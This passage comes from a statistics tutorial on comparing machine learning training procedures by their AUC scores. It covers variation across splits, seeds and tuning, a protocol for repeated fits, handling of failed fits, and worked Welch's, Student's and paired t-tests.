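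The table below uses Hanley and McNeil's formula to do a similar check for AUC on the splits used by Singh and colleagues and by Raste and colleagues. The calculation treats the model as fixed and accounts for every test set coming from the same limited pool of cases.

| Data | Test cases per split (positive / negative) | Range expected from test cases alone | Range observed for the different algorithms |
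|---|---|---|---|
| 681 heart patients, 100 splits | 112 / 92 | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| 2,691 heart patients, 100 splits | 157 / 650 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Telescope, 50 splits | 2,470 / 1,330 | 0.016 | 0.014 to 0.018 |
| Loans, 50 splits | 2,000 / 198,000 | 0.022 | 0.017 to 0.019 |

Differences in the test cases alone can account for nearly all of the variation in AUC between splits. The size of the rarer class again limits how precisely AUC can be measured. The loan test set was more than 50 times larger than the telescope test set, but it contained only about 2,000 bad loans, and its AUC varied slightly more.

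The split can have a large effect on single scores, but much of that effect cancels out when algorithms are compared on the same split. The variation due to each seed does not cancel out. Raste and colleagues trained four algorithms on ten splits of a bicycle-rental dataset, with ten seeds for each split. The same three splits gave all four algorithms their best scores, and another split gave them all their worst. This task used squared error, but the same pattern appeared with AUC in the liver-cancer study.

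*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) gives another estimate of the two effects, training noise and the choice of test problems. Its automated planning experiments used three seeds, two of which happened to set aside the same test problems. The scores for those two differed by 1.5 points, which can only be training noise. The third seed set aside different problems, and its score was 11 points away. The scores were hit rates on only 5 to 10 problems in each area, so the choice of problems was bound to matter a lot.

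*Crossing the Validation Crisis* compares refitting on one split with refitting on redrawn splits. It measures the benefit of repeated fits by how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally steady score. On simulated data with squared error, 20 fits of a small neural network were equivalent to a test set 2.1 times larger on one split and 6.7 times larger on redrawn splits. Ridge regression, a linear method that always gives the same model when fitted to the same data, gained nothing from repetition on one split, but redrawing the split was equivalent to a test set 3.9 times larger.

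### Lucky seeds

If one of 50 seeds scores well above the others on the test set, it may have produced a better model, or its model may just happen to do well on these test cases. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan tried to distinguish these explanations by training an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and splitting the 10,000 test images into two halves. Jordan measured accuracy rather than AUC.

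After full training, the top quarter of fits on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the best fit on the first half was no better than average. If some seeds gave better models, the fits that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second.

This happens because different fits make their mistakes on different images, almost independently. For example, 36.2% of the fits classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of fits would get both right, and 21.83% did. It is as if each fit tossed a separate coin for every difficult image, so a fit that gets more right on one set of images has no advantage on the next.

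Jordan estimated how much the fits really differed. Their accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, but on an unlimited supply of similar images it would have been about 0.033 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so only about 5% of the variance in test-set accuracy reflected real differences in quality. A fit that scores 0.3 points above average on the test set should therefore be only about 0.015 points better than average on new images.

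A buyer gains very little by retraining such a procedure 50 times and keeping the best model. But a researcher who compares procedures using a single fit of each can still be misled by 0.149 points or more.

The result has exceptions, some of them in Jordan's own experiments:

- **Short training.** After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set, and about 0.52 points of it was real.
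- **Unstable training.** Jordan adapted two sizes of the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, 1,000 times each. The larger version had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 on new cases. For the smaller version, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21.
- **A different kind of test data.** On three sets of images that differed systematically from the training images, the real variance between fits was at least six times larger than on ordinary test images.

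Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated the half-and-half test with another measure. They counted the test images for which software could prove that no slight change to the image would alter the network's answer. Over ten seeds, the counts on the two halves had a correlation above 0.96 for handwritten digits, so seeds that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. For pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. With ten seeds and 50 images in each half, these correlations are imprecise, but the result for digits is far from Jordan's. Whether a seed's high score reflects a better model therefore depends on the measure and the data.

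None of these experiments used AUC, but the two test sets of Zech and colleagues give some indirect evidence. Real differences between the 50 models should remain when the test set grows. For effusion, the width fell from 0.018 on 792 images to 0.004 on 22,433, so real differences explain at most about 5% of the variance on the small set. For pneumonia, the limit is about 18%. These figures are rough because the small set had a different mix of diseases, but they suggest that for AUC too, most of a lucky seed's apparent advantage is due to the particular images in the test set, at least when those images come from the same source as the training images.

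Bosma and colleagues took their test cases from different hospitals than their training cases. That is close to the third exception above, so their best pancreas fit may really be better than their worst for patients at those hospitals. Scoring all seven fits on more patients from those hospitals would show whether it is, which scores on a single test set can't do.

### Why the spreads differ so much

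Every experiment that varied splits and seeds separately found that changing the split moved scores more than changing the seed. Across experiments, chance changes in score range from a few ten-thousandths to more than a tenth. The number of test cases in the rarer class explains much of that range, and what the researchers allowed to vary explains some of the rest.

Tuning is the easiest source of variation to overlook. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the search for good settings 20 times for each of three search methods, keeping everything else fixed. On average, this caused about as much variation as changing the initial weights. Raste and colleagues tuned once and kept the settings, so their ranges exclude variation from tuning. The liver-cancer study tuned again for every split, so its ranges include it.

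Some procedures also occasionally fail outright, which a standard deviation describes badly. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, trained to predict the star ratings of reviews. XLM-RoBERTa had the higher accuracy in roughly 70 to 85% of single-split comparisons, but a few of its fits failed to learn the task and pulled its average slightly below BERT's. A researcher with one fit of each would usually have picked XLM-RoBERTa, even though averaging hundreds of fits would have favored BERT.

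A borrowed standard deviation is therefore most useful if it comes from the same kind of model, with a similar AUC, a similar number of test cases in the rarer class and the same sources of randomness. The three cancer detectors are perhaps the closest match here for the classifiers with AUCs of 0.841 and 0.845. The detectors' standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.012 are all larger than the difference of 0.004 between the two classifiers.

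## Which things to vary between fits

A standard deviation taken from elsewhere helps with planning, but comparing procedures A and B requires fitting both several times. The meaning of the difference between A and B depends on what the researcher changes from one fit to the next.

### A protocol for repeated fits

These steps produce two lists of AUCs, one per procedure:

1. Write down both procedures in full, the question, the number of fits n, and the number of settings T that each tuning search may try.
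2. Pick one master seed. Derive from it separate seeds for each fit of each procedure and, within a fit, for the split, the tuning search, the initial weights and the data order.
3. For the first fit of A, use the split seed to divide the cases into training, validation and test sets. Keep all cases from one patient in the same set, and put the same number of positives in every test set.
4. Train a model on the training set with each of the T settings, and keep the setting with the highest validation AUC.
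5. Train a final model with that setting, using this fit's own seeds for the initial weights, the data order and any other random operations.
6. Score the test set once with the final model. Store the AUC together with the seeds and the chosen setting.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until A has n AUCs, then do the same for B.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, used nearly this protocol for 40 combinations of network and dataset. Each combination had 30 runs, each with a new split and 30 randomly drawn settings. Their protocol differed mainly in that they kept the best of the 30 trained models instead of training a final one. The experiment used 36,000 trained models and about 8,000 GPU-hours.

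They tested what happens when researchers break step 4 and tune on the test set. When they tuned one model on test data and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved up the ranking. When they tuned every model on test data, the scores were too high by similar amounts, and only two pairs of models swapped places. This is less reassuring for small differences, because the models that swapped were only 0.14 and 0.30 percentage points apart in accuracy, which is about the size of A's lead over B.

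In step 7, B can have its own splits or reuse A's. Separate splits give the two independent groups of AUCs that a two-sample t-test assumes. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends reusing A's splits, because the difficulty of each split then cancels out of the difference in AUC. If B reuses A's splits, the researcher should analyse the n differences with a paired test. A two-sample test would ignore the pairing and usually make the difference look less certain than it is.

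### What the result applies to

A researcher can shorten the protocol by taking a step out of the loop and doing it only once. Each shortcut narrows the conclusion.

| New for each fit | Done once | What the difference applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order | Split, tuning | This split, with these settings |
| Initial weights, data order, split | Tuning | Data of this kind, with these settings |
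| Initial weights, data order, split, tuning | Nothing | Data of this kind, with the whole recipe, including the search for settings |

The first row suits a benchmark with an official split, when the aim is to learn which procedure does better on that benchmark. It can't show whether A would still lead if other patients had been in the training set. The second row addresses that with almost no extra computing time.

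"Data of this kind" means cases like those in the researcher's collection, not patients at another hospital. An ordinary t-test also needs a correction because the redrawn splits overlap.

### The learning rate is a setting

The learning rate controls how far the weights move after each batch of training cases. If it is too low, the network learns too slowly, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. The learning rate and the seed both affect the AUC, but there is a reason to randomise only the seed. A user can look for a good learning rate and expect it to work again on new cases, whereas looking for a good seed is usually a waste of time because most of a lucky seed's advantage disappears on other test cases.

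Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, calls the setting being compared "scientific". It calls a setting "nuisance" if researchers have to optimise it separately for each option to make the comparison fair. The guide usually treats the learning rate as a nuisance setting because its best value tends to change whenever something else in the procedure changes. For example, a network with more layers may need a different learning rate from one with fewer.

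A researcher could handle the learning rate in three ways.

Tuning the learning rate once for each procedure and using that value in every fit takes the least compute. The result then describes A and B at those two learning rates. This is a good choice if users will receive the procedures with the learning rates already set. But a single search can find an unusually good or bad value by chance, and every later fit then uses that value.

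Retuning in every fit, as in step 4, removes this dependence on one search. The AUCs then include the variation from tuning, so the result describes what someone would get by applying the whole procedure to new data. Retuning is the right choice if users will tune for themselves, as a hospital might when it retrains on its own patients each year, but it takes much more computation.

The last option is to draw a learning rate at random from a stated range for each fit. This measures average performance over the range, which is useful if people will use the procedure without tuning it. But the average depends heavily on the range. Suppose procedure A has an expected AUC of 0.845 at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 but only 0.800 at 0.01, while procedure B has 0.841 at all three. A's average over the three rates is 0.830, which is lower than B's, but it would be higher than B's if the range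 excluded 0.01.

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, found such a reversal in a real comparison. They retrained a news summarization model with and without a published change meant to improve its training, and scored each version by the word overlap between its summaries and reference summaries. With the best settings, the modified version scored 44.72 and the original 44.15. Averaged over all 30 combinations of three penalty strengths, two types of noise and five seeds, the modified version scored 41.06, below the original's 44.15. Both differences had p-values below 0.0001.

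Most of the loss came from the strength of the penalty that the new method adds to training. Penalty strength accounted for 15% of the variance in the scores, compared with 0.7% for the seed. The older method has no such penalty, so it had no bad values to average over. Someone who tunes the new method would never use the worst penalty strength, so the first comparison is the relevant one for them. Hagmann and colleagues acknowledge that there are no formal criteria for choosing proper ranges of settings, which is a good reason to avoid this option unless users will pick settings blindly.

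### How tuning can create or hide a difference

Giving both procedures the same learning rate is unfair if that rate suits one better than the other, although researchers often consider it fair. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured how much this can matter for two ways of training small language models. Both use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. One method keeps the strength of the decay constant, and the newer one reduces it during training. The score is bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

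At one shared setting, the newer method led by 0.035, about 35 times the seed noise. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method reduced the lead to 0.0026. The remaining lead was probably real, since it appeared with all four seeds Xin tried. A t-test on the original scores would have been highly significant with only a few fits. The scores did differ at that setting, but more than 90% of the difference came from tuning.

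Poor tuning can also hide a difference. For a model eight times larger, Xin predicted the best settings from the smaller models and then searched for them directly. The newer method led by 0.0051 when both methods had their best settings. It would have led by only 0.0031 if it had used its predicted settings while the other method used its best ones. These figures come from a single seed per setting, so they are less certain than those for the smallest model.

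In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA, which adapts a language model by training a small set of added weights, with nine proposed improvements. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, the best accuracies on mathematics problems, averaged over three runs, were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. The best learning rate differed tenfold between some methods, so a single shared rate would have made some of them look much worse than they were. They also checked 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate.

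The range of the hyperparameter search also matters. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of optimisers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes to its weights. When they tuned only the learning rate, the optimiser Adam classified images less accurately than simpler optimisers. When they also tuned a small constant in Adam's formula, all the optimisers did about equally well. The confidence intervals covered only the variation between runs at the chosen settings, so more fits would have made the first result look even more certain without revealing the problem.

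Both procedures should have the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of trials and the same care in choosing the search ranges. The ranges can differ. Google's guide notes that two optimisers may each have a setting called "learning rate" whose useful values are several orders of magnitude apart. It also recommends checking whether the best value found is near the edge of its range. If it is, a better value may lie outside, and the researcher should widen the search.

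*Moose* (2026), a paper on a system that learns concepts under logical rules, follows both recommendations. It gives every method a search grid of the same size. In a wider test of five learning rates for the paper's own system, the best value fell inside the range in three of four experiments, and the fourth had no clear peak.

Giving each procedure the same number of trials isn't perfectly fair either, because 30 trials cover one setting much more thoroughly than five settings together. But it does show how well each procedure does for someone who can run 30 trials. In the five tasks of *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the variation between tuning searches mostly stopped shrinking before the fiftieth trial, so running many more trials may add little when there are only a few settings to tune.

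### Retuning every fit or tuning once

If each search tries 200 settings, 100 fits with full retuning require about 20,000 training runs, while a single search followed by 100 fits requires about 300. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues report that full retuning took 1,070 hours for 100 fits, while reusing one search took 21 hours, a 51-fold reduction.

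They then checked how well the low-compute design estimated a procedure's average score over all sources of variation. They ran it 20 times, each time with a different set of frozen choices, and measured how much the resulting means differed. For each of three versions of the design, they reported how many fully retuned fits would give an equally steady mean.

| Varied across 100 fits after one tuning search | Equivalent number of fully retuned fits |
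|---|---|
| Initial weights only | At most about 2 |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except tuning | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

A fully retuned fit takes 10.7 hours on average, so two take about 21 hours, the same time as 100 fits that vary only the initial weights. Those 100 fits estimate the overall average no better than the two fully retuned fits. Varying only the initial weights was the most common design in the literature when the group wrote.

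Varying everything except tuning took no more compute and did much better. It matched full retuning in only one of the five tasks, protein binding, which was also the only task the group scored with AUC in this experiment. They suspect it did so well there because tuning caused little variation. One AUC task is not much evidence that a single search is always enough for AUC.

For most researchers, the sensible compromise is to tune each procedure once, with equal budgets, and vary everything else. They should keep the cases used for tuning out of all later test sets. Otherwise a new split can put old validation cases into the test set, and the chosen settings will already suit those cases.

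### Why more fits stop helping

Fits that share a frozen choice tend to be too high or too low together. Suppose a single AUC has variance V when everything varies, including the choice that the researcher has frozen. Let ρ be the correlation between any two fits that share it. The variance of the mean of k fits then follows in three steps:

1. The variance of the sum of k AUCs includes each fit's own variance, which gives kV.
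2. It also includes a covariance of ρV for every ordered pair of different fits. There are k(k − 1) such pairs, which gives k(k − 1)ρV.
3. The mean is the sum divided by k, so its variance is the total divided by k².

The result is the formula of Bouthillier and colleagues:

Var(mean) = V/k + [(k − 1)/k] × ρV

With a correlation of 0.3, five fits give V/5 + 0.8 × 0.3V = 0.44V, and a hundred give V/100 + 0.99 × 0.3V = 0.307V. As the number of fits grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second rises towards 0.3V, so even an unlimited number of fits would give only as much precision as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones.

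The table shows the standard errors if a single AUC has a standard deviation of 0.0045. The last column is the standard error a researcher would typically calculate by dividing the standard deviation of the k AUCs by √k.

| Fits | Standard error if independent | True standard error with ρ = 0.3 | Standard error the researcher calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |

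A shift common to all the fits doesn't add to their spread, so the spread reflects only the remaining 70% of the variance and the calculated value is too small.

Suppose the researcher tunes A and B once each, fits both 100 times and finds a lead of 0.004 for A. Judging by the spread of the AUCs, the standard error of the difference appears to be 0.0005, which would put the lead at more than seven standard errors. But the true standard error is 0.0035, only slightly less than the lead. If the choice held fixed is a split that both procedures share, part of the shift it causes cancels out of the difference. If each procedure has its own tuning search, nothing cancels, because the luck of the two searches is unrelated.

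Varying more things between fits makes single AUCs more scattered, but it can also make their mean more reliable because the fits have less in common. Keeping a choice fixed is only a problem if the researcher's conclusion goes beyond that choice. For example, a claim about A and B at two stated learning rates doesn't need to account for chance variation in the tuning search. The same reasoning applies to the shared test set of Knopov and Shvai.

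### Seeds, failed fits and stopping

Fregonara and colleagues derived all their seeds from one master seed with a function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing. The function ensures that the derived seeds are all different, and anyone with the master seed can regenerate them.

Researchers should test the seeds before starting the experiment. For each source of variation, Bouthillier and colleagues tried five seeds and ran each five times to check that runs with the same seed gave the same results. They also interrupted and resumed training, and found many bugs through these tests. It is just as useful to check that changing a seed changes the results. If changing the data-order seed leaves the AUC exactly the same, the program is probably not using that seed. Researchers should also run A and B on the same type of machine, because results can differ between GPU models.

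Some fits will crash, run out of memory or fail to learn. A network that gives every case the same score has an AUC of 0.5, and this result belongs with the others. Dropping it would make an unreliable procedure look better than it is, as it would have for XLM-RoBERTa.

A crash is harder to deal with because it leaves no AUC to record. Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies* that discarding failures or filling in a made-up score is usually inappropriate. They recommend a fallback that a real user would choose. If users of A would restart a crashed run with a new seed, the researcher can make that restart part of procedure A and report how often it was necessary. If a power cut stopped the run, repeating it with the same seed is enough, because the failure had nothing to do with A.

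Removing failed runs for both procedures can also distort the comparison. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) describes a comparison of methods for combining the results of several studies. One method tended to fail when none of the simulated studies had a significant result. Deleting those rounds for every method left mostly misleading data, and another method's false-positive rate changed radically.

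Researchers often don't report failures. Wünsch and colleagues cite a review that found only 12 of 85 relevant articles reported how often their methods converged. Writing a plan in advance makes this omission less likely. The plan in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) commits its authors to report the share of failed runs for each method and not to replace those runs with successful ones. If more than 10% of runs fail in any setting, they may change the simulation but must disclose the changes.

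The plan should also set the number of fits in advance. Checking the result after every few fits and stopping as soon as A is significantly ahead raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another opportunity for one. If the planned number proves too small, running a new set of fits with new seeds and analysing it separately is safer.

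## The two-sample t-test worked through on AUC scores

Suppose the researcher planned eight fits of each procedure, all on one split, with settings tuned once and a separate seed for every fit. The fits give these test AUCs:

- **A:** 0.842, 0.848, 0.839, 0.851, 0.845, 0.847, 0.840, 0.848
- **B:** 0.838, 0.844, 0.836, 0.846, 0.841, 0.839, 0.845, 0.839

A averages 0.845 and B averages 0.841, so A leads by 0.004 again. But the two lists overlap a good deal. A researcher who ran only one fit of each procedure would have seen one of 64 possible pairs of these scores, and B is ahead in 12 of those pairs and tied in three. The t-test checks whether a lead of 0.004 between two averages of eight is large compared with the lead that chance alone would produce.

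### Student's and Welch's formulas

Let x̄_A be the mean AUC of procedure A's fits, s_A their standard deviation and n_A their number, and likewise for B. Welch's statistic is the difference between the means divided by its estimated standard error:

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B)

If the true standard deviations were known, t would follow a bell curve whenever the procedures had equal expected AUCs. The researcher has only estimates from a few fits, and sometimes both lists happen to be bunched together, which makes the standard error too small and t too large. The t-distribution allows for this. It looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, and its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information there is about the spread. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, so a larger t is needed to be convincing. For Welch's test, the Welch–Satterthwaite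 formula gives the degrees of freedom, ν:

ν = (s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B)² / [(s²_A/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s²_B/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)]

The result is usually not a whole number. It never exceeds n_A + n_B − 2, and it falls when one procedure contributes most of the uncertainty.

Student's test is older and assumes that both procedures have the same true standard deviation. It pools the two lists to estimate it:

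s²_p = [(n_A − 1)s²_A + (n_B − 1)s²_B] / (n_A + n_B − 2)

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / [s_p × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Student's test always has n_A + n_B − 2 degrees of freedom. With equal numbers of fits, Student's and Welch's tests give the same t and differ only in the degrees of freedom. With unequal numbers, their results can differ widely. Suppose A takes a lot of compute to fit and has only five fits, with a standard deviation of 0.010, while B has 20 fits and a standard deviation of 0.003. Pooling gives B's smaller variance more weight because B has more fits, so Student's standard error is 0.0025, while Welch's is 0.0045. For a lead of 0.006, Student's p-value is 0.02 and Welch's is 0.25.

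This is the main reason to prefer Welch's test. *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (Delacre, Lakens and Leys, 2017) argues that equal variances are rare and that Welch's test loses little when they occur. It also advises against testing for equal variances to decide which t-test to use, because that often leads to the wrong choice. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares six tests and also recommends Welch's for repeated training runs. In SciPy, a Python library, setting equal_var=False selects Welch's test.

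De Winter (2025), in the supplementary data for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, reports that Welch's test gives too many false positives when the data are skewed and the groups differ in size. He also doubts that two groups with different variances often have exactly equal means, which is the situation Welch's test is meant for. The first objection matters less for model fits than for psychology, because the researcher can run the same number of fits for each model.

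*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) used Welch's test to compare a new language model design with three alternatives, training each design three times with varied data order and initial weights. Against one alternative, t was −6.78 and p was 0.0017. Against another, t was further from zero (−7.88) but p was higher (0.0022), because the test had fewer degrees of freedom. With three fits per design, the degrees of freedom can lie anywhere between two and four, and the second comparison had fewer because its two spreads were more unequal. Three fits were enough here only because the differences were at least about seven times their standard errors.

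### The eight fits step by step

1. **Variances.** A's squared distances from its mean add up to 0.000128, and B's add up to 0.000092. Dividing each by seven gives variances of 0.0000183 and 0.0000131, so the standard deviations are 0.0043 and 0.0036.
2. **Standard error.** Dividing each variance by eight and adding the results gives 0.00000393. The square root is 0.00198.
3. **The statistic.** t = 0.004/0.00198 = 2.02.
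4. **Degrees of freedom.** The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives 13.6.
5. **The p-value.** A t-distribution with 13.6 degrees of freedom is at least 2.02 away from zero, in either direction, with probability 0.064.
6. **The 95% interval.** The middle 95% of that distribution lies within 2.15 of zero. The interval is therefore 0.004 ± 2.15 × 0.00198, or −0.0003 to 0.0083.

Student's test has 14 degrees of freedom and gives p = 0.063, so the choice of test hardly matters here. Replacing the t-distribution with a normal distribution would matter more, because it would give p = 0.044.

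If the researcher had run 20 fits of each procedure and found the same means and standard deviations, the standard error would be 0.00125, t would be 3.19 and p would be about 0.003, with an interval from 0.0015 to 0.0065. A's lead over B would be the same, and their individual fits would overlap just as much.

### What the p-value means

The null hypothesis, which the test may lead us to reject, is that A and B have the same expected AUC. Only the seeds varied, so expected AUC here means the average over seeds on this split with these settings.

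The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. Here p = 0.064, so if a researcher repeatedly compared two equally good procedures, using eight fits of each, about one comparison in 16 would give a t this extreme.

The calculation of p = 0.064 assumes that the procedures are equal, so it doesn't give a 6.4% chance that they are equal or a 93.6% chance that A is better. Those chances also depend on what was plausible beforehand. If A trains on ten times as much data as B, p = 0.064 probably reflects a real improvement, with too few fits to show it clearly, whereas even p = 0.01 is most likely a coincidence if the two differ only in the name of a log file.

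The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference either. In the example, it fell from 0.064 to 0.003 while the difference stayed at 0.004. A high p-value doesn't show that there is no difference, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) stresses, because there may be a difference that is obscured by noise and would show up with more fits.

The p-values above are two-sided, so they count leads for B as well as for A. Monea and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. In the eight-fit example, a one-sided test for A would halve the p-value to 0.032. A one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction before seeing any scores and would treat a large lead for B as no evidence for A. Choosing the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false positives. A researcher who wants to know which procedure is better should use the two-sided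 test.

### The significance threshold

The researcher declares a difference if the p-value is below a significance threshold, usually 0.05. If the test's assumptions hold, a threshold of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% of comparisons in which there is no true difference.

A 5% threshold means that about 5% of useless changes will give significant results, but the share of significant results that are false can be much higher. Suppose a team tries 100 changes to its training procedure, ten of which really help, and its test detects eight of those ten. Among the 90 useless changes, about four or five will also give significant results by chance. More than a third of the team's 12 or 13 discoveries will then be false.

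The threshold limits the false positive rate only if the researcher sets it before seeing the results. Someone who planned to use 0.05, gets p = 0.064 and then decides that 0.10 is reasonable for an exploratory study has really been using 0.10 all along. The choice of 0.05 is only a convention. Colas and colleagues recommend a lower threshold, such as 0.01, when the test's assumptions are in doubt, because the real false positive rate can then exceed the nominal one.

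A threshold also treats nearly identical results differently. In the example, p-values of 0.051 and 0.049 correspond to leads that differ by only about 0.00004, if the standard error stays the same. If only A's fifth fit had changed, from 0.845 to 0.848, p would have been just under 0.05, and a paper might have reported a significant improvement.

The report should therefore give the difference and its 95% interval along with the p-value. The interval contains every true difference that the test would not reject at the 0.05 threshold, so it includes zero exactly when p is above 0.05. In the example, it runs from a negligible lead for B to a lead for A twice the observed size. Calling the result "not significant" would hide that A may well be better by 0.008, and calling it "nearly significant" would hide that A may not be better at all.

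The interval also prevents the opposite mistake of treating a difference as important because its p-value is small. With hundreds of fits, an AUC difference of 0.0003 can have a tiny p-value. If nobody would change procedures for a difference that small, an interval from 0.0001 to 0.0005 shows that the result has no practical importance.

### What the test assumes

**Independent fits.** Each number in the lists must come from its own fit, and knowing how one fit turned out must not help to predict another. The most common way to break this rule is to count the same fit several times. If the researcher saved five versions of each model during training and entered all 40 AUCs per procedure, the standard error would shrink by more than half with no new fits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models with random rewards, avoids this by treating the training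 seed as the unit of replication, averaging the saved versions within each seed and phase of training before comparing the averages. It also notes that its 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds. Fits on redrawn splits are not fully independent either, because their data overlap.

**The means should be roughly normal.** The t-distribution is exact if single AUCs are normally distributed, but in practice it is enough for their means to be close to normal, and averaging helps with that. Comparing two lists of equal length also helps, because a similar skew in both largely cancels out of the difference. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that a normal distribution described the variation in scores well. Knopov and Shvai found a skewed distribution among 1,000 fits of a small image classifier. Most accuracies were close together, but a tenth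 were at least 0.02 below the median, and the worst was 0.08 below it. Eight fits per list are too few to check the shape properly, but a quick plot of all 16 scores will show an obvious outlier.

**No rare failures.** Knopov and Shvai warn that a few fits don't protect against a procedure that occasionally fails outright. Suppose one in 20 of A's fits learns nothing and scores 0.5. These failures lower A's expected AUC by about 0.017, more than four times its lead over B, so B is clearly better on average. Yet 66% of the time, eight fits of A will include no failure, and the researcher will see A ahead with nothing in the scores to suggest that it can fail.

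If a fit does fail, the t-test is not very informative. Replacing the last 0.848 in A's list with 0.5 turns A's lead of 0.004 into a deficit of 0.040, with a standard error of 0.043 and a p-value of about 0.4. That result is correct in the sense that one failure in eight fits is little evidence of how often A fails, but it is useless as a summary. It is better to report the number of failures separately, next to the comparison of all the fits.

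### Fits matched by split

When A and B share their splits, the paired test uses the n differences between matched scores. Let d̄ be the mean of these differences and s_d their standard deviation. The paired statistic is:

t = d̄ / (s_d/√n), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

Pairing can help because of the formula for the variance of a difference. If σ_A and σ_B are the true standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between paired scores, then:

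Var(A − B) = σ²_A + σ²_B − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Shared splits tend to make ρ positive, so the last term reduces the variance. ρ is zero for unrelated fits. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives the unpaired standard deviation as σ_A + σ_B in an appendix, but the correct value is √(σ²_A + σ²_B), so pairing reduces the standard deviation by less than the appendix implies.

Pairing can still help a great deal. *Comparing Models Using the Training Set*, a page from an online textbook, compares logistic regression with a neural network on data from the dating site OkCupid, using the same ten folds for both. The AUCs ranged from about 0.83 to 0.85 across the folds, and the two models' AUCs had a correlation of 0.96. The neural network's mean AUC was 0.003 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.004. A paired test on the published AUCs gives a p-value below 0.005, while Welch's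 test on the same 20 numbers gives about 0.4, because it treats the differences between folds as noise. The textbook describes the difference between the models as apparently real but negligible. The folds share most of their training data, so the true uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests.

Pairing also roughly halves the degrees of freedom. With eight pairs and equal spreads, this raises the cut-off for t at the 0.05 threshold from 2.14 to 2.36, so pairing narrows the interval only if ρ is above about 0.18. With three pairs, ρ has to be above about 0.58.

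The pairs must also be real. The 16 fits in the main example had separate seeds and one common split, so the order of each list is arbitrary. If the researcher paired them anyway, in list order, the p-value would be 0.03. Shuffling one list would give a different p-value, and someone who tried several orders could pick the result they liked.

### Matching by seed alone

Researchers often run both procedures with seeds 1 to 10 and treat the fits as matched. If the seed determines the split, each pair of fits does share the same split. If it only sets the initial weights and the data order, there is little reason to expect matching to help, because the same random numbers can affect the two procedures quite differently. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses four matched seeds for each of its object detectors but notes that this doesn't make the runs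 identical, since the training images and the resulting course of training differ.

In two comparisons of small image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai ran both procedures with the same seeds, ten per comparison, and measured the correlation between the paired accuracies. It was −0.23 when the procedures differed in their optimiser and −0.44 when they differed in their activation function, the rule that determines a unit's output. If both procedures' accuracies had equal spreads, correlations like these would make the variance of the difference 23% and 44% larger than for unrelated fits. Ten pairs are too few to show that the true correlations are negative, but there is no sign that matching the seeds helped.

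Knopov and Shvai found the same pattern in the individual test images of their AUC study. Scores from the two training methods had a correlation of 0.878 when the fits shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not, so the similarity came from the images, and sharing a seed added almost nothing.

A shared seed is more useful when both procedures inherit something substantial from it, such as a pretrained model. In another of their comparisons, runs at two learning rates started from the same 25 pretrained language models, and the correlation was 0.48. Three comparisons between shorter and longer pretraining gave correlations of −0.43, −0.51 and +0.80, but each had only five pairs, which is too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

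The simplest approach for fits on a fixed split is therefore to give every fit its own seed and use Welch's test. A researcher who has already reused the seeds can use the paired test, which accounts for positive or negative correlation but has fewer degrees of freedom.

### Other tests on the same scores

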